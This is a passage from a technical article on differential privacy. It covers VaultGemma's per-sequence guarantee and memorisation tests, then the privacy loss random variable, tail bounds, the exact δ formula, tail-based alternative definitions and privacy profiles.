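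Even "everything one person contributed" can be ambiguous. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating private synthetic data, discusses emails, which a data holder can attribute to the sender alone or to several people. If each email is attributed only to its sender, the unit protected by a user-level guarantee includes the emails a person wrote but not those others wrote to them. The guide recommends units at least as large as a user whenever possible. If the unit is a single email, a model could still memorise a bank account number that appears in many of one user's emails.

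### The guarantee of VaultGemma

Text from the web often cannot be reliably linked to a particular person, so developers of language models may have to choose another unit. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that it had trained from scratch with DP-SGD. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ under the zero-out relation. The unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 750 English words.

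For text that appears in only one sequence, the probability of any answer from the model is at most e² (about 7.4) times what it would be without that sequence, plus δ. In Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that the model "essentially does not know" a fact found in a single sequence. This claim is stronger than the guarantee at ε = 2, which allows the probability of an answer to rise from 1% to 7.4%. The guarantee is very strong for a long random secret. If a sequence contains a random 16-digit number, the model has at most about a one in nine billion chance of producing it in reply to a given prompt.

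An attacker may already know that a sequence was in the data and want to find out which of two versions the data contained. This case calls for the replacement relation, for which the general conversion gives ε = 4 and δ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Someone whose text fills many sequences gets far less protection. For ten sequences, or about 7,500 words, group privacy gives ε = 20 and δ ≈ 0.008, and e^20 is about 485 million. At 13 sequences, or about 10,000 words, the converted δ exceeds 1, so the published ε and δ give no guarantee for that person's writing as a whole. A method like Ganesh's would give a better bound, but ε would still be at least in the twenties if the published figure for one sequence is exact. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that user-level privacy would be a better choice where data map clearly to users.

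A short text can also end up in several sequences. Google's pipeline sampled some documents up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. It also split long documents and packed short ones together to fill the sequences. Repeated sequences count as separate units under the guarantee, so for a document that appears in seven of them, ε is 14 and δ is about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

VaultGemma's δ is also less conservative than it looks. The 13 trillion training tokens would fill about 12.7 billion sequences. Taking n as the number of sequences, nδ is about 1.4, whereas the usual rule is to keep it well below 1. With Gaussian noise, however, any excess of the privacy loss over ε is usually small.

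Google tested VaultGemma for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and comparing its continuations with the next 50 tokens. Google detected no memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (2026), Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested repeated text, for which the guarantee is weakest. They used 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 7.6% of them, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a non-private model from the same family.

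Diwan and colleagues could not check how often the passages occurred in VaultGemma's own training data. Gemma 2 2B is also about twice as large as VaultGemma, and larger models tend to memorise more, so private training may not explain the whole gap. The results are compatible with Google's guarantee, which does not treat all copies of a passage as one unit.

### Later models with other units

Developers can also apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune an existing model on new data. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) does this with four models, including VaultGemma and Meta's LLaMA 3.2 1B, at ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. This guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, not the text on which Meta originally trained LLaMA. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security. VaultGemma's original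 training text keeps its own guarantee, because fine-tuning on unrelated data is post-processing.

In a keyboard app, each text comes from a known device, so neighbouring datasets can differ by all of one device's text rather than a single passage. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes language models with up to 10 million parameters for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard. The privacy calculation accounts for how many times each device can contribute to training, so the protection covers the device's whole contribution.

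Daly and colleagues report the leakage as zero-concentrated differential privacy, which is based on the distribution of the privacy loss. Their new English model scores 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model then in use, and typing speed stayed about the same in a live test. A standard formula given by Kazan and colleagues converts these scores to ε ≈ 4.7 and ε ≈ 8.3 at VaultGemma's δ.

The keyboard model's guarantee of ε = 4.7 covers much more text than VaultGemma's ε = 2 for one sequence. VaultGemma's bound rises to ε = 6 for three sequences, so the keyboard model's guarantee better protects anyone who has typed more than about 2,000 words. Under that guarantee, a person who types on both a phone and a tablet counts as two units.

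## Privacy loss as a random variable

ε limits how strongly any output can favour one of two neighbouring datasets over the other. Most outputs stay below this limit, and with Gaussian noise a few exceed it. A finer description gives the strength of the evidence for each output separately, and how often each strength occurs.

For neighbouring datasets x and x′, the *privacy loss* at an output y is

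f(y) = ln(Pr[M(x) = y] / Pr[M(x′) = y]).

If y is three times as likely under x as under x′, the loss is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If it is half as likely, the loss is ln(1/2) ≈ −0.69. Ted describes the loss in *The privacy loss random variable* as the actual value of ε for one output.

The *privacy loss random variable* Z is the value of f(y) when y comes from running M on x.

This definition treats x as the real dataset. A positive loss means the output is evidence for x, and a loss of zero means the output is equally likely under both datasets. A negative loss means the output is evidence for x′, which misleads the attacker. The loss is the change in the logarithm of the attacker's odds on x against x′. *Privacy Loss as a Random Variable* points out that a negative loss can also do harm, because people may suffer from evidence that they were absent from a dataset.

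An output's privacy loss contains all the information in the output that helps distinguish x from x′. Steinke derives this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, according to which no test between two distributions is better than comparing the loss with a threshold.

With continuous noise, every exact output has probability zero, so f(y) is the logarithm of a ratio of densities. Some mechanisms need a ratio of probabilities at some outputs and a ratio of densities at others. Suppose a data holder adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ln 3 to a count and replaces negative results with zero. The output is then exactly zero with probability 1/54 if the true count is 3 and 1/18 if it is 2. If x has the count of 3 and x′ the count of 2, the loss at zero is −ln 3, from a ratio of probabilities, while the loss at any positive output comes from a ratio of densities. The Radon–Nikodym derivative covers all these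 cases. It is a function r(y) such that, for every set S of outputs, Pr[M(x) ∈ S] equals the average of r(y) over the outputs y of M(x′), counting outputs outside S as zero. The loss is ln r(y).

### Reversed order and infinite loss

Swapping x and x′ reverses the sign of f(y) at every output y. It also changes how often outputs occur, because they are now drawn from M(x′), so the resulting privacy loss does not have the same distribution as −Z.

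For example, a mechanism might print "ill" with probability 1/2 if a certain person is ill, and print nothing in all other cases. If the person is healthy in x and ill in x′, the mechanism run on x always prints nothing, which is twice as likely under x as under x′, so Z is always ln 2. If the person is ill in x and healthy in x′, the mechanism prints nothing half the time, and then Z = −ln 2. The other half of the time it prints "ill", which has probability zero under x′, so Z = ∞.

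An output with a loss of +∞ lets the attacker rule out x′ with certainty. *Privacy Loss Classes* (Sommer, Meiser and Mohammadi, 2019) calls such outputs distinguishing events. Z never equals −∞, because that would require an output that is impossible under x.

Some authors exclude infinite losses. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Rothblum, 2016) defines Z only when the same outputs are possible under both datasets. Canonne and colleagues leave Z undefined when some output is possible under x but not under x′. Neither convention covers binomial noise, because its highest output is possible under only one of two neighbouring datasets. Allowing Z = ∞ extends the definition to this mechanism.

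### Four loss distributions

In the following examples, 418 people have a certain illness in dataset x and 417 in x′, because one person is ill in x and healthy in x′.

In randomised response, each person answers truthfully with probability 3/4. Only the answer of the person whose data differ affects the privacy loss, because the other answers cancel in the ratio. Under x, that person says "yes" with probability 3/4, which gives a loss of ln 3, and "no" with probability 1/4, which gives a loss of −ln 3.

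With Laplace noise of scale 1/ln 3, the loss at a published value y is ln 3 · (|y − 417| − |y − 418|). If y is 418 or more, the first distance is larger by 1, so the loss is ln 3. This happens when the noise is zero or positive, which has probability 1/2. If y is 417 or less, the loss is −ln 3. This happens when the noise is −1 or lower, which has probability ½ · e^(−ln 3) = 1/6. In the remaining third of cases, y lies between 417 and 418, and the loss rises linearly from −ln 3 to ln 3.

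**Gaussian noise of variance σ².** Let d be the difference between the true statistics under x and x′, and let g be the noise, so that y lies g above the true value for x and g + d above the one for x′. The constants in front of the two normal densities cancel, which leaves

f(y) = ((g + d)² − g²)/(2σ²) = d²/(2σ²) + (d/σ²)g.

The first term is a constant, and the second is normal with mean 0 and variance (d²/σ⁴) · σ² = d²/σ². Z is therefore normal, and its variance is twice its mean. In the worst case d equals the sensitivity Δ, so the mean is ρ = Δ²/(2σ²) and the variance is 2ρ. For a count with σ² = 3, the mean is 1/6 and the variance is 1/3.

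**Random publication.** The mechanism publishes each complete record with probability δ, independently of the others. If it publishes the record that differs, the output is impossible under x′, so Z = ∞ with probability δ. Otherwise, if x′ contains a changed version of the record, the output is equally likely under both datasets and Z = 0. If x′ lacks the record, the output is 1 − δ times as likely under x as under x′, so Z = ln(1 − δ), or roughly −δ.

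| Mechanism | Values of Z | Probability that Z < 0 | Probability that Z > ln 3 | Mean of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | ln 3 or −ln 3 | 25% | 0 | 0.55 |
| Laplace noise, scale 1/ln 3 | From −ln 3 to ln 3 | 29% | 0 | 0.43 |
| Gaussian noise, σ² = 3 | Any finite number | 39% | 5% | 0.17 |
| Random publication | 0 or ∞ | 0 | δ | ∞ |

The privacy loss distribution for randomised response has two spikes, at −ln 3 and ln 3. Laplace noise has spikes at the same two values, with some of the probability spread between them, more densely towards ln 3. Both mechanisms satisfy pure differential privacy with ε = ln 3, but randomised response reaches the maximum loss three quarters of the time and Laplace noise only half the time.

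With Gaussian noise, the privacy loss Z follows a bell curve centred slightly above zero. Half of the time the loss is below 1/6, a ratio of 1.18, but for about one output in twenty it exceeds ln 3. More noise moves the curve towards zero and makes it narrower. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula from *Our Data, Ourselves* gives noise with a standard deviation of 10.8. Z then has a mean of 0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.093.

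Under random publication, the privacy loss Z is zero with probability close to 1 and infinite otherwise. Sommer and colleagues show that uniform noise also gives a loss that is either zero or infinite. Suppose the holder adds a whole number from −4 to 4 to the count, each with probability 1/9. A count of 418 then gives an output from 414 to 422, and a count of 417 gives one from 413 to 421. Under x, Z is infinite when the output is 422, which has probability 1/9, and zero otherwise.

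Publishing each record with probability 1/9 gives exactly the same distribution of Z as publishing a count that is off by at most 4, although most people would consider it far worse. A stranger can read a published medical record without any prior knowledge, whereas an output of 422 exposes one person only to someone who already knows about the other 417 patients. Z measures how well an output separates x from x′, so using it means assuming the better-informed attacker in both cases.

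### The change-of-distribution rule

Z describes outputs of M(x), but many calculations also need probabilities under M(x′). One rule provides them without a second analysis of the mechanism. Write P for the distribution of M(x) and Q for the distribution of M(x′). For any function g of the loss,

E_Q[g(f(y))] = E_P[g(Z) · e^(−Z)],

where E_Q is the average over outputs drawn from Q and E_P the average over outputs drawn from P.

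To prove the rule, write the left side as a sum over outputs, then multiply and divide each term by P(y):

Σ g(f(y)) · Q(y) = Σ g(f(y)) · (Q(y)/P(y)) · P(y).

The definition of the loss gives P(y)/Q(y) = e^(f(y)), so Q(y)/P(y) = e^(−f(y)). The right side is therefore the average of g(Z) · e^(−Z) under P. For continuous outputs, integrals of densities replace the sums.

In randomised response, for example, let g be 1 when the loss is ln 3 and 0 otherwise. The left side is then the probability that the person, whose true answer under x′ is "no", answers "yes", which is 1/4. The right side is 3/4 · e^(−ln 3), which is also 1/4.

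The proof divides by P(y), so it requires every output that is possible under x′ to be possible under x. It still holds if some outputs are possible only under x. Their loss is infinite and e^(−∞) = 0, so they correctly contribute nothing to the average under Q.

Setting g = 1 makes the left side 1, so the average of e^(−Z) must also be 1. Any proposed distribution of Z can be checked against this condition. For randomised response, the average is 3/4 · 1/3 + 1/4 · 3 = 1. This condition is also why the Gaussian variance is twice the mean. If Z is normal with mean m and variance v, the average of e^(−Z) is e^(−m + v/2), which equals 1 only if v = 2m.

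If some outputs are possible only under x′, the average of e^(−Z) is 1 minus their probability under x′. These outputs have infinite loss in the reverse order. The distribution of Z in one order therefore determines the distribution in the other, as Sommer and colleagues show. Each finite loss z becomes −z, its probability is multiplied by e^(−z), and the missing probability is placed at ∞. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) uses the same conversion to calculate guarantees for both adding and removing a record.

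If x is the healthy dataset, the mechanism that prints "ill" always has Z = ln 2, so the average of e^(−Z) is 1/2. In the reversed order, the loss is therefore −ln 2 with probability 1/2 and infinite with probability 1/2, which matches the direct calculation. For Gaussian noise, the loss has the same normal distribution in both orders.

### The largest loss and the average loss

Pure ε-differential privacy means that Z never exceeds ε for any pair of neighbouring datasets, in either order, because checking single outputs is enough when δ = 0. Since the bound holds in both orders, Z is also never below −ε. If δ is positive, Z may exceed ε, and δ limits how often and by how much.

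Even under pure differential privacy, Z cannot equal ε all the time. Suppose Z = ε with probability p. By the change-of-distribution rule, the outputs with this loss have probability p · e^(−ε) under x′. All other outputs have probability 1 − p under x and 1 − p · e^(−ε) under x′. In the reversed order, the second probability can be at most e^ε times the first, so

1 − p · e^(−ε) ≤ e^ε · (1 − p).

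Solving for p gives p ≤ e^ε/(1 + e^ε), a bound that Steinke states without proof. For ε = ln 3 the bound is 3/4, which randomised response reaches. No mechanism with the same ε can produce its maximum loss more often.

The mean of Z is the sum of P(y) · ln(P(y)/Q(y)) over all outputs y, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, although Z itself often is. Since e^(−Z) is at least 1 − Z, the mean of e^(−Z) is at least 1 minus the mean of Z. The mean of e^(−Z) is also at most 1, so the mean of Z is at least zero, and on average the output is evidence for the real dataset.

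Bounding only the mean of Z gives a weak guarantee. Suppose a mechanism prints a certain sentence with probability one in a thousand under x and one in a billion under x′, and otherwise prints nothing. When the sentence appears, it is a million times as likely under x, so the loss is 13.8, but the mean of Z is only about 0.013. Randomised response has the same mean at ε ≈ 0.16, where no answer is more than 1.17 times as likely under one dataset as under the other. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a PhD thesis that surveys variants of differential privacy, lists the guarantee based on the mean as Kullback–Leibler privacy and notes that it gives little weight to the worst outputs.

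### From confidence gain to the privacy loss distribution

The concept is older than differential privacy. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* traces it to the 2003 paper in which Dinur and Nissim presented their reconstruction attack, where it appears as the attacker's gain in confidence. According to *Privacy Loss as a Random Variable*, Dinur, Dwork and Nissim were the first to bound the expected loss. They did this for binomial noise and found the expected loss to be much smaller than the worst case.

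Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan extended this finding in *Boosting and Differential Privacy* (2010) to every mechanism that satisfies pure differential privacy. They proved that if the loss never exceeds ε, whichever of the two neighboring datasets comes first, its mean is at most ε(e^ε − 1). For ε = 0.1, this bound is about 0.0105, roughly a tenth of the maximum loss.

A short proof adds the mean privacy losses for the two orders of P and Q, which gives the sum of (P(y) − Q(y)) · f(y) over all outputs. In each term, f(y) lies between −ε and ε, and P(y) and Q(y) differ by at most e^ε − 1 times the smaller of the two. The smaller probabilities add up to at most 1, so the sum is at most ε(e^ε − 1). Neither mean is negative, so each is also at most ε(e^ε − 1).

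The mean privacy loss is small because positive and negative losses nearly cancel. In randomised response at ε = 0.1, people tell the truth 52.5% of the time, so the loss is 0.1 with that probability and −0.1 otherwise, and its mean is only 0.005. This cancellation matters when a data holder runs many analyses, because the worst-case losses rarely all occur together.

Dwork and colleagues worked with the maximum and mean of the loss but did not define Z itself. Steinke credits Dwork and Rothblum with making the concept explicit in 2016, although *Privacy Loss as a Random Variable*, a 2013 blog post by a co-author of the 2010 paper, already defines it. Canonne and colleagues mention that information theorists called the distribution of Z the "relative information spectrum".

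Sommer and colleagues then focused on the whole distribution, which they called the "privacy loss distribution", and included the infinite losses that Dwork and Rothblum had left out. Programs that calculate privacy guarantees now commonly store this distribution and derive ε and δ from it. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) describes how these programs divide the range of losses into a finite grid and round so that the reported leakage is never too low.

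Infinite loss is useful in these programs even for Gaussian noise, whose loss is always finite, because a computer cannot store an infinitely long tail. The Google library used in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) cuts off the tail and assigns its probability to Z = ∞, which can slightly overstate the leakage but cannot understate it.

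## How tail bounds on the privacy loss relate to (ε, δ)

Pure differential privacy requires that the privacy loss Z never exceeds ε. When δ is positive, it is natural to expect the requirement to be that Z exceeds ε with probability at most δ:

Pr[Z > ε] ≤ δ.

Statisticians call a limit on the probability in the upper tail of a distribution a *tail bound*. If the privacy loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ for every pair of neighboring datasets, the mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private. The converse is false, because a mechanism can satisfy the definition with a δ a hundred times smaller than the probability that its privacy loss exceeds ε.

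### A tail bound is sufficient

Suppose the tail bound holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, in both orders. Take one pair x and x′, and again write P and Q for the distributions of M(x) and M(x′). Let B be the set of outputs whose loss exceeds ε. Any set S of outputs consists of a part outside B and a part inside it, so

P(S) ≤ P(S without B) + P(B).

Each output outside B is at most e^ε times as likely under x as under x′, so the first term is at most e^ε · Q(S). The second term is Pr[Z > ε], which is at most δ. Therefore P(S) ≤ e^ε · Q(S) + δ, which is the inequality in the definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

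*Privacy Profiles and Amplification by Subsampling* (Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi, 2020) describes this as a well-known sufficient condition. It is popular because tail bounds are easy to get from standard inequalities that use averages, such as the average of e^Z. But the proof is loose because it counts the whole probability of B toward δ, even though M(x′) may produce the outputs in B almost as often as the ε bound requires.

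### Randomised response just above the limit

Suppose respondents tell the truth with probability e^1.01/(1 + e^1.01), or about 73.3%. This satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = 1.01. What is the smallest δ for which it satisfies (1, δ)-differential privacy?

The loss is 1.01 whenever the person whose data differ answers truthfully, so it exceeds 1 with probability 0.73. The tail bound therefore gives δ = 0.73, a very weak guarantee, but a much smaller δ is enough. The answer that is true under x is 2.746 times as likely under x as under x′, and ε = 1 already allows a factor of 2.718. If that answer is "yes", the event "yes" has probability 0.7330 under x and 0.2670 under x′, so δ must be at least 0.7330 − 2.718 · 0.2670, which is about 0.0073. No other event requires a larger δ, so the mechanism is (1, 0.0073)-differentially private.

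### The worst set of outputs

The same subtraction gives the exact δ for any mechanism. For a set S, the definition requires δ to be at least

P(S) − e^ε · Q(S) = Σ (P(y) − e^ε · Q(y)),

where the sum runs over the outputs y in S. An output with a loss above ε adds a positive amount to this sum, and an output with a loss below ε subtracts from it. The sum is therefore largest when S contains every output with a loss above ε and no output with a loss below it. That set is B.

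Since Q(y) = e^(−f(y)) · P(y), each output in B contributes P(y) · (1 − e^(ε−f(y))). Adding up these contributions gives an average over the outputs of M(x), and the exact condition is

δ ≥ E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Z))].

A mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if this holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, in both orders.

The expression inside the average is a weight between 0 and 1. Outputs with a loss of at most ε have weight 0. The weight is about 1% when the loss exceeds ε by 0.01, 50% when it exceeds ε by ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and 95% when it exceeds ε by 3. An infinite loss has weight 1. In the randomised response example, 73.3% of outputs have a weight of about 1%, so the average is again 0.0073.

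Two other forms of the condition are often easier to use. Let Z′ be the privacy loss with the datasets swapped, so that its outputs come from M(x′). An output of M(x′) lies in B exactly when −Z′ > ε. The quantity P(B) − e^ε · Q(B) is therefore a difference of two tails:

δ ≥ Pr[Z > ε] − e^ε · Pr[−Z′ > ε].

The remaining form is an integral of a single tail:

δ ≥ ∫ e^(ε−z) · Pr[Z > z] dz, with z running from ε to infinity.

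For a loss Z above ε, the weight 1 − e^(ε−Z) is the integral of e^(ε−z) over z from ε to Z. Each level z contributes only when Z > z, so averaging over Z gives the integral of e^(ε−z) · Pr[Z > z] from ε to infinity. The argument also covers infinite losses, which have weight 1, because the integral of e^(ε−z) from ε to infinity is 1.

Which form to use depends on what is known about the privacy loss. A program that stores a table of possible losses can compute the average directly. The difference of tails works well when both distributions have known formulas, as with Gaussian noise. The integral is useful when an upper bound on the tail is known at every level z, because substituting that bound gives a smaller δ than using the tail at ε alone.

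Canonne and colleagues state all three forms and credit the result to earlier work. They say it is implicit in a 2016 paper by Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke and explicit in a 2018 paper by Sebastian Meiser and Esfandiar Mohammadi. Bun and Steinke's paper has the same main title, *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, as the paper by Dwork and Rothblum.

### What δ measures

The probability that the privacy loss exceeds ε can be 100 times larger than δ, so it is inaccurate to describe δ as the probability that the ε bound fails. In the randomised response example, the loss exceeds ε = 1 in 73% of cases, while δ is below 1%. The word "fails" is also misleading, because no answer in that survey is more than 2.75 times as likely under one dataset as under the other, which is only slightly above the ratio of about 2.72 that ε = 1 allows.

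According to *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, describing δ as the probability that the privacy loss exceeds ε fits a different definition, which uses the tail bound itself. Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi (2026) point out in *Information Leakage Envelopes* that the smallest valid δ is a lower bound on this probability, although people usually take it for an upper bound. Steinke's survey proves the exact formula for δ but first introduces δ as "a failure probability".

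δ is an upper bound on the probability of an infinite loss, because such outputs have weight 1. If every loss above ε is infinite, as when a mechanism publishes each record with probability δ, the usual description is exactly right.

*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* attributes to Bun and Steinke an interpretation that treats δ as a probability of failure and is accurate for every mechanism. Suppose that after each output with a loss z above ε, a biased coin toss declares a failure with probability 1 − e^(ε−z). The total probability of a failure is then exactly the smallest valid δ for that pair of datasets. The probability that M(x) produces an output y without a failure is at most e^ε · Q(y), so the ε bound holds for everything that remains. "The bound holds except with probability δ" is thus true if the exception depends on the imaginary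 coin as well as on the output. The paper describes this interpretation as too difficult to explain to policymakers.

### The exact δ for Gaussian noise

With Gaussian noise, the worst-case loss is normal with mean ρ = Δ²/(2σ²) and variance 2ρ, in either order. Write T(u) for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds u. The difference of tails becomes

δ = T((ε − ρ)/√(2ρ)) − e^ε · T((ε + ρ)/√(2ρ)).

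The first term is the tail bound. Steinke shows that no smaller δ works if some pair of neighbours actually differs by Δ.

For a count with σ² = 3 and ε = ln 3, ρ = 1/6 and the privacy loss exceeds ε with probability 0.053. The same outputs have probability 0.0142 under the neighboring dataset, and multiplying this by e^ε = 3 gives 0.0426. The exact δ is the difference, about 0.011. This is a fifth of 0.053, so outputs whose loss exceeds ε have an average weight of 20% in δ. Ted, who uses the same example, describes δ as the mass of all bad events, weighted by how likely and how bad they are.

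The exact formula also lets a data holder add less noise. For a count at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula from *Our Data, Ourselves* gives a standard deviation of 10.8. Requiring Pr[Z > 0.5] ≤ 10⁻⁶ lowers this to 9.6, and the exact formula lowers it to 8.06. At 8.06, the probability that the loss exceeds 0.5 is about 36 times δ.

The gap between the tail probability and the exact δ is smaller when privacy losses above ε exceed it by more. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* considers Gaussian noise at the level the US Census Bureau chose for its 2020 redistricting data, where the mean of Z is 2.63. At ε = 10, the tail probability is about 0.00066 and the exact δ is about 0.00025.

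Computers cannot sample exactly from a continuous normal distribution, so Canonne and colleagues add whole-number noise from a discrete version. The exact δ has the same form, with discrete tail probabilities in place of T. With σ² = 3 and ε = ln 3, the tail probability rises to 0.072 because the noise takes only a few likely values, but δ is still about 0.011.

### From δ back to a tail bound

Although δ does not limit the probability of a loss above ε, it does limit the probability of a loss clearly above ε. If Z exceeds ε + t for some t > 0, its weight is more than 1 − e^(−t). These outputs alone contribute at least (1 − e^(−t)) · Pr[Z > ε + t] to δ, so

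Pr[Z > ε + t] ≤ δ/(1 − e^(−t)).

For a mechanism with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the probability that the privacy loss exceeds 0.6 is at most about 10.5 in a million, and the probability that it exceeds 1.19 is at most about 2 in a million. The bound grows without limit as the threshold approaches ε, so it is not useful at ε itself.

Randomised response shows that the bound cannot be improved in general. The derivation also bounds the probability that Z ≥ ε + t. For ε = 1, t = 0.01 and δ = 0.0073, the bound is 0.733, which is exactly the probability that the loss equals 1.01 under randomised response.

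Saeidian and colleagues state the bound for multiples of ε. For example, the probability that the privacy loss exceeds 2ε is at most δ/(1 − e^(−ε)). They warn that multiplying ε by a constant weakens the guarantee exponentially, while multiplying δ by a constant is usually harmless because δ is tiny. Doubling ε from 1 to 2 raises the permitted ratio of probabilities from 2.7 to 7.4. It is therefore better to add a small t to ε and accept a larger factor on δ. The definition and the tail bound then agree closely enough for most purposes when δ = 10⁻⁶, but a tenfold increase in δ is a serious loss when δ is near 1%.

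Some definitions also limit the outputs that strongly mislead the attacker. Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy*, prove a version of the bound for the probability that Z lies outside the range from −ε′ to ε′, where ε′ = ε + t. Outputs with a loss below −ε′ have a loss above ε′ when the datasets are swapped, so the bound above applies to their total probability under x′. Their total probability under x is smaller by a factor of at least e^(ε′). Counting both kinds of output therefore multiplies the bound by only 1 + e^(−ε′).

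### The tail bound as a definition

The tail bound can itself serve as the definition, which may appeal to people who find it easier to understand. In 2008, Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues defined *probabilistic differential privacy* this way, requiring the loss to stay within ε except with probability δ. Some authors limit only losses above ε, and others also limit losses below −ε.

The difficulty is post-processing. Suppose a mechanism has three outputs:

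| Output | Probability under x | Probability under x′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.01 | 0 | Infinite |
| b | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 |
| c | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| a and b merged | 0.61 | 0.20 | 3.05 |

With ε = ln 3, only output a has a privacy loss above ε, so the mechanism satisfies probabilistic differential privacy with δ = 0.01. No output's loss exceeds ε when x and x′ are swapped, since c is only about twice as likely under x′ as under x. If an analyst then replaces a and b with a single label, that label is 3.05 times as likely under x as under x′, so the loss exceeds ln 3 with probability 0.61. The δ of probabilistic differential privacy therefore rises from 0.01 to 0.61, even though the analyst has only removed information and the attacker can no longer recognise the one output that ruled out x′ with certainty.

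The merger does not change the δ of the standard definition. Before it, a contributes 0.01 and b contributes 0.60 − 3 · 0.20 = 0. Afterwards, the merged label contributes 0.61 − 3 · 0.20 = 0.01.

The problem also arises with less contrived probabilities. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* gives an example in which a person answers the same question twice by randomised response, with fresh coin tosses each time. If each answer is true with probability 3/4, both are true with probability 9/16, and the loss is then 2 ln 3. If the answers disagree, they cancel and the loss is zero. The loss therefore exceeds ½ ln 3 with probability of about 56%. If an analyst discards the second answer, that probability rises to 75%.

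Researchers still use the tail-based δ, which can make results hard to compare. *Provable Mixing Properties of Parallel Mixnets Revisited* (2026) studies networks that shuffle messages to hide who is writing to whom. It uses the tail-based δ, but the earlier estimates it compares its results with use the standard one, so the paper restricts the comparison to large ε. For small ε, nearly every observation can have a privacy loss slightly above ε, which makes the tail-based δ close to 1 while the standard δ is tiny.

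### A tail bound that survives post-processing

In 2022 Daniel Kifer, Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues, most of them at the Census Bureau, argued for a tail-based definition in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*. They argue that the officials who choose privacy parameters need to understand them, and that the standard δ appears to have been chosen for mathematical convenience. An official can readily understand a limit on how often the odds of a correct guess rise by more than a factor of e^ε.

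To keep that meaning, they apply the tail bound to every post-processing of the output. A mechanism satisfies *probabilistically bounded differential privacy* if the privacy loss of anything computed from its output exceeds ε with probability at most δ. They prove that it is enough to check yes-or-no computations. If a "yes" is more than e^ε times as likely under x as under x′, its probability under x must be at most δ.

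Suppose a mechanism adds Gaussian noise with σ² = 3 to a count that is 418 under x and 417 under x′. For ε = ln 3, the worst computation reports whether the published number is above a threshold just over 420. The number is above the threshold with probability 12% under x and 4% under x′. The table compares this δ with the two others for four mechanisms.

| Mechanism | ε | Standard δ | Pr[Z > ε] | Worst tail after post-processing |
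|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response with ε₀ = 1.01 | 1 | 0.0073 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gaussian noise, σ² = 3 | ln 3 | 0.011 | 0.053 | 0.12 |
| Outputs a, b and c | ln 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Publishing a record with probability 0.01 | ln 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.015 |

The last column has a clear meaning, but it doesn't measure how far a loss exceeds the limit. By this measure, randomised response at ε = 1 looks far worse than a mechanism that publishes one record in a hundred, although randomised response never produces strong evidence about anyone. A single value can also change sharply with ε. For the outputs a, b and c, raising ε from ln 3 to ln 4 lowers the worst tail from 0.61 to 0.04.

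Kifer and colleagues show another weakness of using a single pair of ε and δ. Two mechanisms can each satisfy their definition with ε = 1.01 and δ = 0.02, while a mechanism that tosses a fair coin to choose which one to run does not. In their example, one conclusion has probability 2.3% under one dataset and 0.67% under the other, so its privacy loss exceeds ε and its probability exceeds δ. Fixing a δ for every ε removes the problem and makes the definition equivalent to *f*-differential privacy, which limits how low the error rates of an attacker's statistical test can be. The exact values are difficult to compute for most mechanisms, though simple for Gaussian noise.

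Saeidian and colleagues take the same approach with pointwise maximal leakage, which compares how well an attacker can do with and without the output. A tail bound on this measure is not preserved under post-processing either, so they take the worst case over all post-processing. They also find that this worst case may be difficult to calculate exactly, and they derive upper and lower bounds.

The standard δ remains more practical for deciding how much noise to add, because it has an exact formula and gives large losses more weight than small ones. The case for the tail-based alternative is strongest when explaining a guarantee to the public. The arguments for it also support reporting more than one pair of ε and δ.

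### The privacy profile

Every mechanism satisfies the definition for many pairs of ε and δ. Balle and colleagues define a mechanism's *privacy profile* as the function δ(ε) that gives the smallest valid δ for each ε ≥ 0. A mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when δ is at least δ(ε).

For one pair of output distributions, the smallest valid δ is the *hockey-stick divergence*

Σ max(0, P(y) − e^ε · Q(y)),

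where the sum runs over all outputs. The function max(0, u − e^ε) is flat up to e^ε and then rises in a straight line, so its graph resembles a hockey stick. The privacy profile is the largest hockey-stick divergence over all pairs of neighbours. Balle and colleagues trace the link between this divergence and differential privacy to research on formal verification, which began to use it in 2012.

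They calculate the profiles of three common mechanisms. For randomised response that is truthful with probability p, the profile is p − e^ε · (1 − p). For Laplace noise of scale b, it is 1 − e^((ε − Δ/b)/2). Both profiles are zero where these expressions are negative. The Gaussian profile is the formula above. The table shows the results of these formulas for the mechanisms whose loss distributions were compared in the previous section.

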